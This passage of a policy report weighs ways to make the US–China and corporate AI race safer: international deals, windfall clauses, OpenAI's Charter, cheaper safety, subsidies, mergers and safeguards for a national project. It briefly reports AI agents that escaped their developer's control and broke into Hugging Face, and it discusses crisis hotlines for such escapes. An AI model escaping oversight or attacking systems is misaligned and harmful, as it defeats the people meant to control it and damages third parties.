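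Other countries would have less say than the United States and China. In Plan A they join mostly as observers, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. The MIRI draft aims for every country to join but reserves the first seats on the governing council for the United States and China. Giving these two governments more control makes decisions easier, but other countries would have to trust them even though they do not trust each other.

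### Would they sign?

AI Futures Project thinks a deal would suit China because China is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Chinese leaders see themselves as losing. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months, and points out that China is ahead in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and much else that would help it use AI. A government that does not expect to lose might not accept foreign inspectors for the sake of a tie.

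Kokotajlo's side answered that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener on one if China caught up. But the two might then never want a deal at the same time. They probably have the best chance of agreeing while they are evenly matched and face a trust dilemma.

The plan's supporters do not expect it to happen. Friedman reports that individual contributors to Plan A put its chances at 3 to 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

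By early December 2026, diplomacy had not produced limits on AI development, but Chinese leaders had expressed concern. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that "disorderly competition" in AI would become a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. The United States and China also have an official dialogue on AI, which IFP recommends using to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them.

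The incident hotline of September 2026 is a more practical step, though a small one. A hotline lets a government explain that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, before the other side mistakes the damage for an attack. That would have mattered if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead. But a hotline helps only after someone notices that something has gone wrong. It does not slow AI development or show what is happening inside a data centre.

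In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Because the United States and China both belong to the G20, the compact could bring them into talks without either having to ask the other first. The proposal does not yet include a limit on pace, and getting 20 or so members to agree usually means asking less of each.

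The United States could also start without China. Kokotajlo now thinks it should first regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He expects this to slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. Engineers could also build and test the monitoring equipment that any agreement would need, without waiting for a treaty.

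## Can racing be made less rewarding, or safety cheaper?

A limit on the pace of AI development works only if someone can enforce it, by counting chips or inspecting laboratories. Governments and companies could instead reduce what a developer gains by hurrying, or lower the cost of being careful, and let each developer choose its own pace.

Making catastrophe look worse may not be enough to discourage racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe does not affect each player's decision about when to deploy, because it would hurt every player. The gap between winning and losing does affect that decision, and developers can narrow it by agreeing in advance to share the prize.

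### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any extreme profits they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for the sake of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added it to the Armstrong race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

A company that loses the race gets none of the profits the winner keeps, but it benefits as much as the winner does from any medical research the winner funds. The more the winner has promised to give away, the less a company loses by coming second, and the less tempted it is to cut safety.

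The model needs two new numbers. One is t, the share of the prize that the companies pledge. The other is d, how bad a company considers the donation, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With a clause, companies behave as if their enmity, e, had fallen to

e × (1 − t) / (1 − t × d).

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the risk of disaster without a clause is 60%. If the companies pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the risk falls to 28%. A pledge of about 65% would remove the risk. In this model, any pledge makes an unsafe race safer as long as the companies prefer the donation to a disaster.

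Bova and colleagues also consider two companies that sign before they know who is ahead. With a maximum capability of 2, enmity of 0.5 and d at 0.2, their formulas give:

| Share of prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

Both companies do better if they promise to give everything away, because they are then much more likely to survive. This holds when d is below about 0.42. With five companies, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race they would otherwise face is more dangerous.

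A company that is far ahead has less reason to sign. If its lead is at least as large as its enmity, it can win with complete safety anyway, so the clause only costs it money. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to back out after learning their positions. But in the two-company case above, the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time, and it would then prefer no clause.

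Enforcement is another problem, because a company with enormous profits and the world's best AI might be able to obstruct the courts. The paper suggests that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. No company would then be bound while a competitor was not, but any one company could block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

OpenAI has already given up a similar promise. It used to cap its investors' returns, and its nonprofit parent had the right to all profits above the cap. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the company's 2025 restructuring, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the change ended that right. The nonprofit received a 26% stake instead, and will get more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group fears that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed. OpenAI dropped the cap before it had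 any windfall to share, which is a bad sign for other promises that matter only once profits are huge.

A smaller prize would still help if companies could make the promise binding. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the winner's prize by two-thirds leads labs to put about 8% of their computing power into making AI more capable, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%.

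### Joining the leader

A company could also promise to leave the race. OpenAI's 2018 Charter (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents) commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes the typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

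In the Armstrong race, such a promise reduces risk by widening the gap behind the leader. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the second developer is 0.2 behind the leader and the third is 0.5 behind the leader. If the second drops out, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival grows from 0.2 to 0.5, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to zero. But if the third developer is 0.25 behind the leader, the risk falls only to 50%. One company's withdrawal therefore reduces the risk only slightly when another company is close behind it.

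The trigger also leaves OpenAI a great deal of discretion, because OpenAI would judge whether a rival was careful enough and has an obvious interest in deciding that the rival was not. Two evenly matched companies might both have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and each could believe it would get there first. The clause is therefore least likely to take effect in a close race, where it would do the most good.

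It is unclear whether the clause still has any force. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires its restructured company to publish the Charter, which describes the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. A California court would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware News (2025) lists a more direct condition, that the company use the Charter's principles. But Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to stop and assist would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. A court would also struggle to enforce the clause because it leaves the details to later, case-by-case agreements.

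OpenAI's more recent statements leave the clause out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but temporary collaboration is much less than giving up the race. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by these new principles. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that it still holds to the old promise and to explain how it would carry it out. OpenAI has not publicly withdrawn the Charter, but rivals have little reason to slow down because of a promise OpenAI no longer mentions.

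### Making safety cheaper

Safety methods that slow development less help whichever developer wins, so nobody has to predict the winner or persuade it to sign an agreement. In Armstrong's model of the race, such methods can substantially reduce the risk of disaster.

Developers may spend some of the gain on speed, however. Gan calculates what happens when the same amount of safety research produces more knowledge:

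| Productivity of safety research | Computing power for capability research | Risk if labs kept their old pace | Risk at the pace they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% |
| Doubled | 95% | 32% | 44% |

The labs go faster because a month's delay now prevents less harm. Their speedup undoes between a quarter and a third of the improvement, but the race still ends up safer. The outcome can be worse if danger is the only thing making developers wait. In an example by Stafford and colleagues, a safer technology raised the total risk.

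Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power, which developers need for both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who each buy computing power and divide it between the two. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, and more safety work improves its odds of avoiding a disaster. But safety becomes harder to achieve as performance rises. A number θ measures how much harder, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

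If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for each purpose, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

2^(α − θβ),

where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power. Take α and β as 0.5, and a developer with a 20% risk, which is odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 0.5, doubling lowers the risk to about 17%. If θ is 1.5, doubling raises it to about 23%, because the system becomes more powerful faster than the developer can make it safe.

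Cheaper chips therefore make a race between identical developers safer when the safety tax, θ, is below α/β, and more dangerous when it is above. A tax on chips would have the opposite effect. Nobody knows whether θ is above or below α/β for AI. Jensen and colleagues cite an early finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models get bigger. This is weak evidence about today's agents, because the models of 2022 could do little damage by themselves.

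### Subsidising one developer

A government could give cheap computing power to just one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make the risk of disaster as low as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can stop worrying about performance and use its computing power for safety. But a moderate subsidy can make things worse, because the race continues with a more powerful competitor in it.

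Which developer should receive a moderate subsidy depends on the size of the safety tax. If the tax is fairly high, helping the more productive developer is usually better, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. If the tax is low, helping the weaker one can be better, because a developer that falls too far behind cuts corners on safety. If the tax is very high, it may be best to subsidise nobody.

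Subsidising the more careful developer is often a mistake. When only the winner can cause a disaster, it is reliably right only if the rival thinks safety is far easier than it is. If the two developers differ less, the subsidy can frighten the less careful one into cutting safety further, by more than the careful one can make up for. In some cases it is safer to subsidise the less careful developer, because it then feels less pressure to race, and the careful one cuts safety less in response than its rival would.

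These results are patterns found by a computer search over many sets of assumptions, and have not been proved. The result for very large subsidies fails if a developer wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, as many AI companies do.

A subsidy for safety work alone might not avoid these problems, because a company could accept free computers for safety and move its own computers into capability research. Inspectors would have to check that its total safety effort had grown. Jensen and colleagues report that in a 2021 model by Han and colleagues, rewarding safe development and taxing unsafe development could each reduce risk, but only the tax could go too far and hold back useful innovation.

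### Fewer competitors

A subsidy large enough to drive everyone else out of the race is a costly way to create a monopoly. Governments could reduce the number of competitors more directly by allowing or ordering mergers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety towards speed. Merging firms would therefore make the industry safer even if the industry kept all its computers and researchers. In UChicago Harris (2026), their university's account of the work, Dziuda recommends combining policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because, in their model, extra resources lower the risk only when there are few firms.

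In Gan's model, too, two labs run less risk than three. A single lab would have no competitors and would bear all of the industry's losses, so by the model's reasoning it would go as slowly as labs under a common rule. But each lab in the model has only its own computers. A real merger would pool them, which could make the combined company faster than any of the original ones.

A government could instead start its own cautious project and leave the private companies in place. UChicago Harris reports that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage its competitors to be more careful. Gan's results are less encouraging, because the other labs slow down only modestly even when one lab almost stops. A public project would also need a real chance of winning, or companies could ignore it.

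### One national project

The most extreme option is a single national project. It would end the race between domestic companies and let one authority pause all frontier work. It could also better protect models from theft. According to a RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), stopping determined states from stealing models may be impossible without government help.

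But a government might create the project to race. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A project with that purpose could turn a commercial race into a race between states, with more enmity and no customers to satisfy. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

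The paper proposes seven safeguards for such a project:

- Staff report to its leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- Both technical staff and leaders can order an emergency pause, and work continues past each checkpoint only with a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts has legal power from Congress to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model.
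- Internal auditors check how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including theft, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
- Another team develops ways to verify an international agreement.
- The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research.

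For urgent warnings, the paper suggests copying a system American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But slow communication is not always the problem. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to its hacking test on 27 June, weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". A faster warning system would not have corrected that mistaken advice. Fixed rules about when to pause would have been more useful.

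The head of the safety committee at OpenAI's nonprofit testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, so a board with the power to stop work may use it. But Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, had any staff of its own. A national board would need enough staff to find problems that the project's leaders had not reported.

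Most of the seven safeguards protect more against losing control of AI than against the people in charge. Planning for an internal power grab helps only if the planners are not loyal to the person attempting it. Experts in AI risk may also struggle to resist a president who controls the project's budget and can replace its managers. Congress and the courts would need their own access to the project, and outside auditors would have to check its models for secret loyalties. Keeping at least one independent competitor would provide another check, but some racing would continue.

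### Do these measures work between states?

| Measure | Danger it lowers | Danger it may raise | Between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the prize | Racing, and so loss of control | Victory by a careless developer that has not signed | Only in part, because military power is hard to share |
| Joining the leader | Racing near the finish | Concentrated power, and loss of control if the leader is careless | Possibly, if one state is well ahead |
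| Cheaper safety | Loss of control, whoever wins | Faster racing | Yes, if the methods don't also reveal how to build stronger AI |
| Fewer competitors | Racing within one country | Concentrated power and a fiercer race between states | No, because the rival state remains |

Making safety cheaper is the easiest approach to extend to states. The United States would benefit if a Chinese laboratory used better safety methods, even without an agreement between the two countries, because an AI that escaped in either country could harm both.

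Sharing profits would do less, because a state that fears domination is not mainly worried about money. It would also want a guarantee that the winner would leave it alone, but no court could enforce one once the winner had a decisive advantage. A state might leave the race if it received something valuable before then. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader shares some of its technology with the laggard, which stops competing in return. The leader has a reason to offer this only when the laggard is not too close behind. The United States and China, which are months apart, may be too evenly matched for either to accept second place.
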